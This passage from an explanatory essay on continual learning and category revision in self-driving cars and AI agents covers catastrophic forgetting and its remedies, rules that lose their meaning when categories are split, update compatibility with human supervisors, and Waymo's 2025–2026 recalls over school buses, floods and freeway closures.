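The strict column is the relevant one for a deployed system, because a car that files delivery robots under "litter bin" will treat them as litter bins, no matter how a researcher later matches the labels. The high scores on everyday objects also warrant some caution. GET builds on CLIP, a network trained on a huge collection of captioned images, so many of the "new" classes were probably new only to the classifier on top.

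All of these tests give the model the number of classes, let it analyse the unlabelled collection before scoring, and use images in good condition. Mishra, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) made the task more like deployment in *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery*. Their system gets only the names of the known classes and a stream of degraded images, and half the classes in the stream are new. It uses a buffer of early images to adjust its features, places a central point for each class it finds, and assigns each later image to the nearest point.

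With ten classes, accuracy was 65% on known classes and 47% on new ones. On ImageNet-C, a much larger collection, it was 25% and 20%. These tests use the scoring that Wang and colleagues criticise, so the figures for new classes could be too high. The method still beat seven adapted alternatives overall on these datasets, and stayed ahead when it had to estimate the number of new classes.

Repeated discovery is even harder. In *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2026), a system discovered new bird species over five rounds. Its overall accuracy fell from 80% after the first round to 59% after the fifth. At that point, it scored 78% on old species and 39% on new ones. Better features help somewhat. In *Identifying Latent Concepts and Structures for Generalized Category Discovery* (2026), representing images through shared components raised accuracy on new car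 models by an average of 6 percentage points across four existing methods. None of these results would justify letting a car create categories and act on them without anyone checking.

### Clusters that don't matter for action

These benchmarks measure how well a system recovers classes that people chose, such as bird species. Even a system with a perfect score may cluster data by differences that don't affect how to act, such as the weather or the number of cars in view.

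*Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data* (Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues, 2026) defines a scenario much like a situation category, in that a new one begins only when the correct behaviour for the car changes. A car following another along a motorway stays in the same scenario when the road bends or someone overtakes, but a vehicle cutting in starts a new one.

A clustering algorithm sorted recordings of lane changes into 64 clusters. Researchers then altered 50 of the recordings by adding a distant car that kept a constant speed and had no effect on the driver. Ideally, each altered recording would stay in its original cluster, but only 6.8% did. The algorithm had grouped the scenes largely by features irrelevant to the driving.

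The researchers then trained the clustering model to also predict the driver's manoeuvre and how strongly each nearby vehicle influenced it. The share of altered recordings that stayed in the same cluster rose to 56.8%. The improvement was large, but the test was small, and an irrelevant car still moved more than four in ten recordings to a different cluster.

Another limitation of recordings, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they show what drivers did, even if it was wrong. In Austin, six vehicles passed a school bus while it was loading. A system that learned its categories from their behaviour could put such a bus in the same category as any other stopped vehicle.

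Finer categories don't solve the problem. In an earlier study, *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) compared catalogues of 64, 128 and 253 categories of motorway traffic scenarios. The larger catalogues reproduced the vehicles' movements more closely, but they were hardly better at predicting whether a vehicle would keep its lane or change to the left or right. All three were about 86% or 87% accurate.

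The extra categories also require more data. The researchers estimated how many scenarios a company must collect to be 95% sure of seeing every known category, plus any new one that makes up at least 1 in 1,000 scenarios. The estimate rose from 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories to 35,773 with 253, because many of the finer categories are rare. Both figures are approximations from a limited number of simulations. The researchers found no reliable way to measure the best number of categories. The recordings alone probably can't provide one, since the right number depends on what the car can do and how serious its mistakes are.

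### Splitting a category that hides failures

A system can recognise a category accurately on average and still fail badly on some of its members. Suppose a car encounters 1,000 loading school buses, 950 full-size and 50 short. It misses 5 of the full-size buses and 25 of the short ones, so it recognises 97% overall but only half of the short ones.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the treatment for the condition, and 0.77 for those without a drain, who still needed the diagnosis.

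If engineers already suspect that a model does poorly on a subgroup, they can label its members and measure the error rate. Otherwise an algorithm can search for such subgroups by clustering cases on both their features and the model's errors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a tool that does this, *Domino*, which also suggests a description of each subgroup in words. In tests with 1,235 known subgroups, it found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

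A search like this also finds subgroups that aren't real. If a model makes errors on 3% of cases at random, and an algorithm examines 200 groups of 20, about four of them will have an error rate of 15% or more by chance. Engineers therefore need to confirm a suspected subgroup on recordings that the search didn't use.

How engineers should fix a model depends on why it fails. If a car fails to recognize short school buses, it needs more examples of them and a better membership test, but no new category, because short buses call for the same response as long ones. When a bus is loading on the far side of a central barrier, Texas law lets oncoming traffic continue, so a car that always stops will wait needlessly, and more pictures of buses won't help. The engineers should split the category according to whether there is a barrier between the car and the bus, because the two situations need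 different responses.

Merging two categories is worthwhile when they call for the same predictions and response. Suppose 2 of 40 stopped vans pull out as a self-driving car approaches, and so do 3 of 60 stopped cars. Both rates are 5%, with standard errors of 3.4 and 2.8 percentage points. Merging the records reduces the standard error to 2.2 points. Rare categories benefit most, since they have the least data. But similar rates in small samples can hide a real difference, and a difference that doesn't matter today may matter once the self-driving car learns a new manoeuvre. If the company keeps the original labels in its records, engineers can undo the merger.

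### Rules written for the old categories

Rules often stay in use after the categories they mention have changed. Suppose a car has the rule "never pass a school bus with its stop arm out", and engineers split that category into "loading bus" and "broken-down bus with its arm stuck out". If the rule still refers to the old label, it may no longer apply to either new category, and the software may not report an error. If both new categories inherit the rule, the car will wait behind a broken-down bus until someone intervenes.

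Peter de Blanc (2011) studied the general problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what exists, and its goals may refer to things in that model. When the agent replaces the model, the old goals may have no definite meaning in the new one. De Blanc proposed translating them by finding, for each new state, the old states that it most resembles:

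value of new state s = Σ φ(o | s) × value of old state o, summed over the old states

The weight φ(o | s) measures how closely s corresponds to o. De Blanc's method searches for weights that make the two models' predictions as similar as possible, both for what the agent will observe and for the effects of its actions.

This translation gives every new state a value, but the value may be wrong. The broken-down bus looks like a loading bus and behaves like a parked vehicle. Suppose it is weighted 0.6 as a loading bus and 0.4 as a parked vehicle. If the penalty for passing is 500 for a loading bus and 0 for a parked vehicle, the penalty for passing the broken-down bus is 300, and the car keeps waiting. The original penalty was there to protect children crossing the road, but the translation doesn't take that reason into account.

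De Blanc presented his method as a first approach for small models and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their beliefs change. Wei Dai (2012) took up this question in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. He imagined a robot that collects loose change and has a world model made up of everyday objects such as coins. When someone upgrades the model to particle physics, which has no coins, the robot's goal no longer refers to anything in the model. Dai treated the problem as unsolved for people as well as machines, since human values also refer to things that a better theory might describe differently.

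Stuart Armstrong's *Model Splintering* (2020) considers cases in which features that used to occur together stop doing so, such as the stop arm and the children when a bus breaks down. An agent that can detect this could act cautiously or ask a person what the goal was meant to cover. That is more practical for a robotaxi company than an automatic translation, because the people who wrote the rule, or at least records of their reasons, are usually still available.

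Before releasing a revised set of categories, engineers can list every rule that uses an old category and replay recordings from each new one to see which rules still apply. Until someone has reviewed a rule, the new categories can keep its restrictions but shouldn't automatically keep its permissions. For example, a rule allowing cars to pass parked vehicles was reasonable until someone noticed that some of those vehicles were short school buses. The company's safety statistics also need review. If a release moves short buses into the school-bus category, recorded violations may rise even though the cars are driving better, because the earlier count left out violations involving short buses.

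## Learning something new without losing the old

When engineers train a network on a new or redrawn category, it can get worse at what it already did well. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that involved adding 1, such as 4 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on 17 sums that involved adding 2. After a single round of the new sums, the network no longer answered the old ones properly.

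### Why new training overwrites old abilities

A network uses the same weights for many of its answers. Training on a new case changes weights to reduce the error on that case, regardless of which other answers depend on them.

Suppose a car decides whether to wait behind a stopped vehicle by calculating a score:

score = w₁ × large vehicle + w₂ × flashing lights + w₃ × stop arm out

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the car waits if the score is above 1.5. The weights start at 0. Loading buses have all three features, and training raises every weight to 1, which gives them a score of 3. Engineers then notice that the car also waits behind roadworks lorries, which are large and have flashing lights but no stop arm. They train it on these lorries alone, with a target score of 0.

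| Training | w₁, w₂, w₃ | Loading bus | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses only | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Buses, then lorries only | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Buses, then a mixture of both | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 0 |

Training on lorries alone corrects how the car handles lorries but makes it pass buses that are loading. The last row shows that one set of weights can handle both. The car lost its earlier behaviour around buses because nothing in the new training data showed that the old weights still mattered for them.

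### Replaying old examples

*Replay* mixes stored examples of the old categories into the new training data, as in the last row of the table. It can work well even in a small model. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a language model with 2 billion weights that learned, in stages, to turn people's requests into settings for computing resources. Without protection against forgetting, the model left out required clauses and invented setting names when it returned to earlier kinds of request. On one of two sequences of tasks, it did no better than a method that copied the answer to the most similar training example. With replay, its results came within 0.05 of those from training on all the tasks at once.

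Replay requires storage and computation, which matters most on small devices. *Hypnos* (2026), a platform for such devices, is designed around the problem that the store of examples grows with the number of classes, and that fetching examples from memory can take orders of magnitude more energy than the computation itself.

Some companies can't keep old data, or never had it because another company trained the original model. A language model can instead generate examples of its own earlier behaviour. The developers of Jupiter-N, a language model built on Nemotron 3 Super, combined some of the original training data, which is public, with responses that the unmodified model generated (*Jupiter-N Technical Report*, 2026). They could aim the generated examples at skills they wanted to keep, such as following instructions. Replaying a model's own answers also preserves its mistakes, unless someone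 removes them first.

### Penalising changes to important weights

*Elastic weight consolidation*, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), needs no old examples during the new training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and makes the important ones harder to move. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) gives the formula:

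L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ ÷ 2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)², summed over the weights

Here L_B is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after the old task. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, which reflects how sharply the old model's predictions change when the weight changes. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

Take a single weight w whose best value for the old task was 0. The error on the new task is (w − 4)², so training without a penalty would move the weight to 4. With a penalty of 3w², training minimises:

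(w − 4)² + 3w²

The slope, 2(w − 4) + 6w, is zero at w = 1, so the weight settles at 1 instead of 4. If the weight had mattered little to the old task and the penalty were only 0.1w², it would settle at about 3.6.

The method therefore gives up some new learning to protect the old. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original paper, confirmed this on altered images of handwritten digits. The penalty greatly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed learning on new tasks.

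Penalties also add up across tasks. If five earlier tasks each put a penalty of 3w² on the same weight, the weight settles at 0.25 and the network barely learns the sixth task. Engineers can weaken the penalties, but then the network does worse on the older tasks. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* reports that old tasks become hard to maintain as their number grows, because the weights saturate.

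Another weakness is that the formula treats each weight separately. Adding a penalty of 2 × (change)² for each weight in the lorry example gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A bus then scores 2 and a lorry scores 1, so both are on the correct side of the 1.5 threshold, but only by 0.5. Replay does better because the buses in the mixture push w₃ up to compensate for the fall in the other two weights, while the penalty can only hold w₃ where it was.

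Both remedies may be unnecessary if successive batches of data are alike. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), three manufacturing batches contained the same type of battery cell, and training on all of them together worked better than training on them in sequence with the penalty.

### Adding separate parts

A third remedy freezes the old weights and adds new ones. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, does this cheaply. If a layer's weights form a table W, it leaves W alone and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

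new layer = W + B × A

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has about 16.8 million weights. If the short side of both B and A is 16, they have about 131,000 weights in total, or 0.8% as many. Transformer compares such an addition to a sticky note in a cookbook, and warns that it suits small updates but not large changes of skill.

Freezing can prevent forgetting completely if the frozen part already has the features the system needs. In one test of factory inspection, *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) measured no forgetting in a system whose feature-producing network was frozen, compared with 0.023 for one that used replay. But a frozen network can't develop new features, so if nothing in it represents a stop arm, no small addition that reads its final features can recover that information.

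Using separate parts of a system for different tasks protects old abilities only if later training doesn't change the parts they depend on. When each task has its own part, the system has to work out which one to use, and a wrong choice can look much like forgetting. Sharing one part across all tasks removes that choice, but each update can then overwrite the last.

### The remedies in driving software

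In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested these risks on two planners, the parts of a driving system that choose the car's path. They updated each planner on seven groups of scenes from recordings of real driving, one group after another, then tested each version in 56 short simulations. The table shows the final driving scores, where 1 is perfect. It also shows how many simulations each version failed that the deployed planner had passed, and how many it passed that the deployed planner had failed.

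| Version | PlanTF: score | Passes lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: score | Passes lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed planner | 0.53 | – | 0.82 | – |
| All weights trained | 0.26 | 19 / 4 | 0.54 | 14 / 3 |
| Small added part only | 0.38 | 12 / 4 | 0.32 | 28 / 2 |
| Added part with replay | 0.45 | 9 / 5 | 0.83 | 1 / 2 |
| Added part with gradient projection | 0.41 | 9 / 3 | 0.83 | 1 / 3 |

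Gradient projection is a relative of the penalty. It removes the component of each weight change that would most affect earlier groups.

In Diffusion Planner, training only the added part did more harm than training the whole model, although it involved just 0.6% as many weights. All seven groups shared that part, and it affected every path the planner chose. Most of the damage came from the last group trained, "stationary". Training another group after it undid much of the damage. A company that tested only the final version could therefore miss how fragile its method was.

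Replay and projection prevented the collapse, but on a larger set of 630 simulations, every final version from these runs scored below its deployed planner. Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss but still produced no gain in the driving score, so forgetting can't fully explain the lower scores. The researchers used a fixed training recipe and kept the last version of each run, whereas a company would normally try several recipes and discard the failures.

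### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its *plasticity*, the ability to learn anything new. In "Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning" (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy on each new task fell from about 89% early in the series to about 77% by the 2,000th task, roughly what a much simpler linear model achieves.

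One cause is that units in the network stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If training makes that input negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero and small changes to its weights have no effect, so standard training has no signal for reviving it. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets a small fraction of the least useful units as training goes on.

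Engineers check for forgetting by retesting the network on old cases. To check for a loss of plasticity, they can train the old network and a fresh one on the same new cases and see whether the old one performs worse. The remedies for these problems can conflict. A penalty that protects old abilities makes weights harder to change, while resetting units to restore plasticity can erase something the network still needs.

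*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) argues that research has focused too much on retention, and proposes judging a learner by how well it performs while it adapts to a changing stream. It doesn't claim that this is the right goal in every setting. A self-driving car could do well by that measure during the summer holidays, when it sees few school buses, and still have forgotten how to recognize them by September.

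### What language models forget

Developers adapt language models in two main ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example answers, usually from people or another model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

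Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models by each method. They taught a language model with 3 billion weights to do mathematics, answer science questions or use software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can. They then tested unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge for the language model and opening drawers for the robot. Among models that performed similarly on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

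Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far a model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the original model. They measured this by the *KL divergence*:

KL = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) ÷ q(y)), summed over the possible answers y

Here p is the original model's probability for an answer and q is the new model's. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and three models assign these probabilities:

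| Model | A | B | Wrong answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0.31 |
| After imitating examples that use B | 5% | 85% | 10% | 1.49 |

Both new models are right 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens A, because the original model already produced it more often. Imitation moves the model towards B, which is no more correct. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, the KL divergence accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image experiment, they could calculate which correct labels would move the model least, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

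Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in both Llama and Qwen models, and attributed this to training on the model's own outputs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning disrupted fewer of a model's internal circuits but adapted more slowly.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute the conclusion, arguing that many comparisons used settings chosen to maximise the new skill, without regard to what the model lost. In a tool-use task, supervised fine-tuning with smaller batches and a lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, scored 1.03 percentage points less on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. They also reran the case in which Chen's group had found the most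 forgetting. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task and lost essentially nothing.

Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings, so careless tuning can't explain every difference. But the findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because a low learning rate probably keeps a model close to the original, which the KL result supports. For a company updating an agent, measuring old abilities when choosing the settings may matter more than the choice of method. Low learning rates also need many more training steps, but *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that adding replay allows a high learning rate without much forgetting. It also notes that forgetting can affect a model's safety behaviour as well as its accuracy.

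### Five years of factory data at Bosch

Most of these experiments create their sequence of tasks by dividing up an existing dataset. In the predictive-maintenance study at Bosch, the sequence came from new product configurations that the company introduced. The model always had to determine whether a machine needed maintenance, but the data changed with each configuration.

Feuerriegel combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which aims for good results even under unfavourable conditions. The 40% reduction in cost-related indicators is relative to baselines that also included methods that adapt a model to new data or update it with each new observation.

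Measuring the cost of errors is more useful than measuring accuracy alone, because a benchmark that reports only accuracy can favour the more expensive model. Suppose 100 machines out of 10,000 are about to fail. Model A misses 50 of them and raises no false alarms, while model B misses 10 and raises 90 false alarms. Model A makes half as many errors, but if a missed failure costs 50 times as much as a needless inspection, its errors cost as much as 2,500 needless inspections and model B's cost as much as 590.

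Ordinary replay is difficult at Bosch because the company can't keep all its sensor data. In related work there, *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) reconstructed some of the old training data from the network's weights and replayed it alongside the new data. This is possible because training tends to move a network towards weights that separate its examples by the widest possible margin, and those weights depend on the examples. Deleting the original files may therefore not remove all the information they contained. The method improved results on public datasets and on Bosch's.

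Even five years at one company can't establish how well such methods work in other factories. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for industrial inspection, lists changes that its tests omit, including new inspection hardware, revised quality standards and gradual changes in how people label defects. A revised standard is especially difficult to handle because it makes the old labels wrong, so a method that perfectly preserves them will keep making errors under the new standard.

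### Freezing the weights and keeping notes

An agent with an experience store can learn without changing its weights. After a task, it records what happened or a lesson from it, along with a list of numbers that represents the situation. New entries don't overwrite old ones. When a new task arrives, the agent converts the situation into numbers in the same way, finds the entries with the closest numbers and adds them to the model's input.

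*Holding a Steady Course* (2026) describes a store of lessons that raised agents' success rates by 4.2 to 21.7 percentage points across three models. But gains can be small even when agents receive feedback. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), 17 agent set-ups retried tasks after receiving diagnostic feedback. All but one did better overall, but the median gain was only 5.33 points.

A stored lesson is useful only if the agent retrieves it when it applies. If an agent retrieves the right lesson 90% of the time and then applies it correctly 90% of the time, the lesson works in 81% of cases. The agent can also retrieve the wrong lesson. When it sees a school bus loading passengers, the closest match may be a lesson to pass a broken-down school bus, because the two look alike.

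Entries can also contradict each other. Suppose a customer-service agent stored "refunds are allowed within 30 days" last year and "refunds are allowed within 14 days" this month. A question about refunds would match both, so the store needs to record when each rule applied and which one replaced the other. Stores tend to keep outdated knowledge, unlike retrained networks, which may lose old knowledge that is still valid. An entry can also be harmful from the start.

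A growing memory makes each task slower or more expensive. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) compared ways of supplying Gemini 3.7 Flash with its past experience during a run of 398 tasks. The run cost about $40 with no memory, $200 with a single shared memory, and $91 when the system sent each task to a smaller, relevant memory. For a robot, delay can matter more than cost. In *Continual Learning for 6-DoF Grasp Synthesis via Experience and Demonstrations* (2026), a robot's memory grew only from 1.20 to 1.35 megabytes, but recalling demonstrations added 700 milliseconds to each planning cycle, roughly doubling the time the robot took to plan a grasp.

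When an agent learns through changes to its weights instead, most of the cost comes at the start. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), training a model on a teacher's corrections cost about $1,250 for one user's stream of tasks. Models trained this way solved 47 to 52 of 100 unfamiliar tasks, compared with 13 to 26 without training. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) kept the weights frozen and gave a robot a written memory for each of 50 tasks. With GPT-6.1-Sol, learning the tasks and attempting them 1,000 times cost $1,911, mostly for the attempts. A store therefore suits rules that change often or apply rarely, while a skill that an agent uses thousands of times a day may be cheaper to train into the weights.

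### Better on average, wrong in new places

An update can raise a system's average accuracy and still introduce errors in cases the old version got right. Suppose a delivery robot decides whether it is safe to cross a road, and a person supervises it remotely. Out of 100 crossings, the old version is right about all 80 by day and wrong about all 20 at night. The supervisor has learned this, so she accepts its daytime decisions and makes the night-time ones herself, getting 18 of the 20 right.

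The new version is right about 72 of the daytime crossings and 18 of the night-time ones:

| Correct decisions out of 100 | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 80 | 90 |
| Robot with the same supervisor | 98 | 90 |

The robot has improved by 10 points, but the team has gotten 8 points worse. The supervisor still trusts the robot by day, when it now makes mistakes, and still focuses her effort on nights, when it needs less help than before. She may not notice the change until a crossing goes wrong.

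Bansal and colleagues studied this problem in "Updates in Human-AI Teams" (2019). In experiments with people, they found that a more accurate update could reduce a team's performance if its errors no longer matched what users had learned to expect. They proposed measuring an update's *compatibility*:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

The robot's compatibility is 72 ÷ 80, or 90%. Bansal and colleagues also added an extra penalty during training for mistakes on cases the old model had handled correctly. This made updates more compatible but sometimes less accurate.

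An average can hide much of this change. In the main PlanTF runs, Li and colleagues found that a single update switched the result between pass and fail in 26% to 29% of simulations outside the group it was training on, but the net change in the pass rate was only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Common measures of planning error could also be misleading. The final PlanTF planner matched the recorded paths of human drivers more closely than the deployed planner did in 6 of 12 runs, but it scored lower than the deployed planner in all 12 when it drove in simulation.

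Engineers can require each update to preserve what the system already does correctly. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) examines a method that searches for improvements to the code around an agent's model and rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. For a large neural network, a ban on all new failures may block every update, because training is partly random. Li and colleagues found that two training runs with the same method but different random seeds produced different outcomes on 4 to 13 of the 56 simulations. A company can allow for that much variation overall and still refuse a release that starts driving past school buses while they are loading. It can also tell supervisors which kinds of situations the robot now handles differently, so they don't have to discover the changes through its mistakes.

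## Correcting a fleet between releases: robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued several recalls over situations that its robotaxis handled badly. These recalls are legal notices, and no car has to go back to a garage. Waymo owns the whole fleet and can update its software remotely, so a fix may already be running by the time the company files. Each filing describes a defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy, so together the filings give outsiders a rare view of release learning in practice.

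| Recall | Situation | Filed | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | school buses loading or unloading | December 2025 | 3,067 | new software, November 2025 |
| 26E026 | flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | limits on where and when the cars drive; final fix to follow |
| 26E035 | freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | new software, June 2026 |
| 26E086 | closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | no driverless freeway rides; final fix to follow |

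Waymo filed recall 26E087, over the police officer's hand signal in Austin, on the same day as 26E086.

### School buses: two categories at once

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking *priority vehicles*, which include public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA for recall 25E084, these features did not cause the fault until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a loading school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

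The car had placed its situation in two categories that call for opposite responses, staying for "school bus loading children" and moving for "blocking a priority vehicle". Choosing the wrong one is a failure of *ranking*. In a failure of *recognition*, the car never places the situation in the right category. The bad ranking probably predated the August release, but it did no harm while the cars rarely classified themselves as blocking a bus. A change to one part of the system exposed a mistake in another, which a test of the new predictions alone could easily have missed.

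The filing gives these dates:

- *Mid-September 2025:* the release reaches most of the fleet.
- *22 September:* a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm is in. Waymo's monitoring picks this up, and the company later identifies it as the first known case.
- *October:* engineers look into a rise in the rate at which cars pass school buses, find the cause and write a correction.
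- *30 October:* a safety committee decides to send the correction as a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule.
- *5 to 17 November:* Waymo installs it across the fleet in stages, after validating it.
- *2 December:* the company's Safety Board reviews the problem, including how often human drivers pass school buses, and decides on a recall.

Correcting the entire fleet took 56 days from the first known case. Waymo links the fault to 12 citations dated between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

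The new software prioritises staying still for a loading bus over clearing the way. This is a more reliable fix than better predictions alone, because the car should stay still even when it incorrectly calculates that it is blocking someone. The fix does not help if the car fails to detect that the bus is loading.

### The violations that continued

The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and by late November it had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing buses illegally since the start of the school year. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a student was still in the road. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that its updates were in place.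 Those five are weak evidence that the updates didn't work, since some cars didn't receive them until 17 November. It is harder to explain the later cases that way. They brought the district's count to 20 by 5 December and 24 by mid-January.

In early December, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours there. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Hafezizadeh said another two or three violations followed.

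That doesn't make the day a failure, because recordings from a parking lot can't change how the fleet drives until they have gone into a release. The choice of data suggests that Waymo also suspected a recognition problem. Recordings of light patterns help a car recognise that a bus is loading, but they do little for the fault in the recall, which arose when a car misjudged whether it was blocking someone.

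NHTSA began investigating after an event in Atlanta, where a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus, drove across the front of it and turned left around it, passing the stop arm on the far side. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's explanation that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign from that angle. However, NHTSA's letter to Waymo notes that the car drove past the bus's crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper, while students were getting off nearby. A human driver could have worked out from either the arm or the students that the bus was unloading. The car's test for an unloading bus apparently depended too much on seeing the lights or the stop arm directly.

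The dates and numbers also suggest more than one cause. Atlanta's schools reported six violations "since May" 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any that came before the August release must have had a different cause from the one in the recall. The two districts had recorded 26 violations by 5 December, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, while Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault. Some of the difference may be violations that led to no citation. On 12 January 2026, the car that drove on after a remote agent's wrong answer had stopped and waited for that answer, so the ranking fault doesn't explain why it drove on.

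NHTSA opened a *recall query*, its review of the remedy, in November 2026. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency found that most of the incidents had occurred after the remedy date. Waymo replied in a statement printed in The Straits Times that it had received no citations since March.

Waymo's reply is somewhat persuasive, even allowing for the summer holidays. The Austin count rose by five in about six school weeks between late November and mid-January. At that pace, Austin alone would have recorded about 17 more violations in the 20 or so school weeks from April to early November. Luck can't plausibly explain a fall to zero, and because every bus there has a camera, violations would probably have been noticed. Something probably improved in early 2026, after the remedy that NHTSA is examining.

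### Flooded roads: the right category, too weak a response

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio.

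The car recognised the danger but responded wrongly, and the filing mentions no competing situation that made it keep driving. Slowing down is enough for a puddle but not for a flood, so the cars may have needed two categories of standing water instead of one. Unlike the school-bus fault, this one did not come from a recent update, since the recall covers software going back to March 2022.

Waymo shrank the operational design domain the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Such a limit can take effect within hours, but the car learns nothing about water from it, and it works only as well as the company can predict floods. The restrictions were apparently not enough, since CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused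 service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing one.

### Closed freeway lanes: recognition, ranking or both

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company lists two groups of failures from the following spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had put some mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other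 freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

The "and/or" may sound evasive, but the two faults can be hard to separate. Suppose that a car compares the penalty for staying near a hazard, which is 20, with the expected penalty for moving into the next lane. The latter is the probability that the lane is closed, multiplied by the penalty for entering a closed lane. (The figures are invented, and Waymo has not published how its planner weighs such choices.)

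| Probability that the lane is closed | Penalty for entering a closed lane | Expected penalty | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | enters: poor recognition |
| 95% | 15 | 14 | enters: poor ranking |
| 40% | 40 | 16 | enters: some of each |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | stays out |

In the third row, engineers could keep the car out by raising either the probability or the penalty to 60. They can find out which fault matters more by replaying the scene in simulation without the hazard. If the car still drives between the cones, it hasn't recognised the closure.

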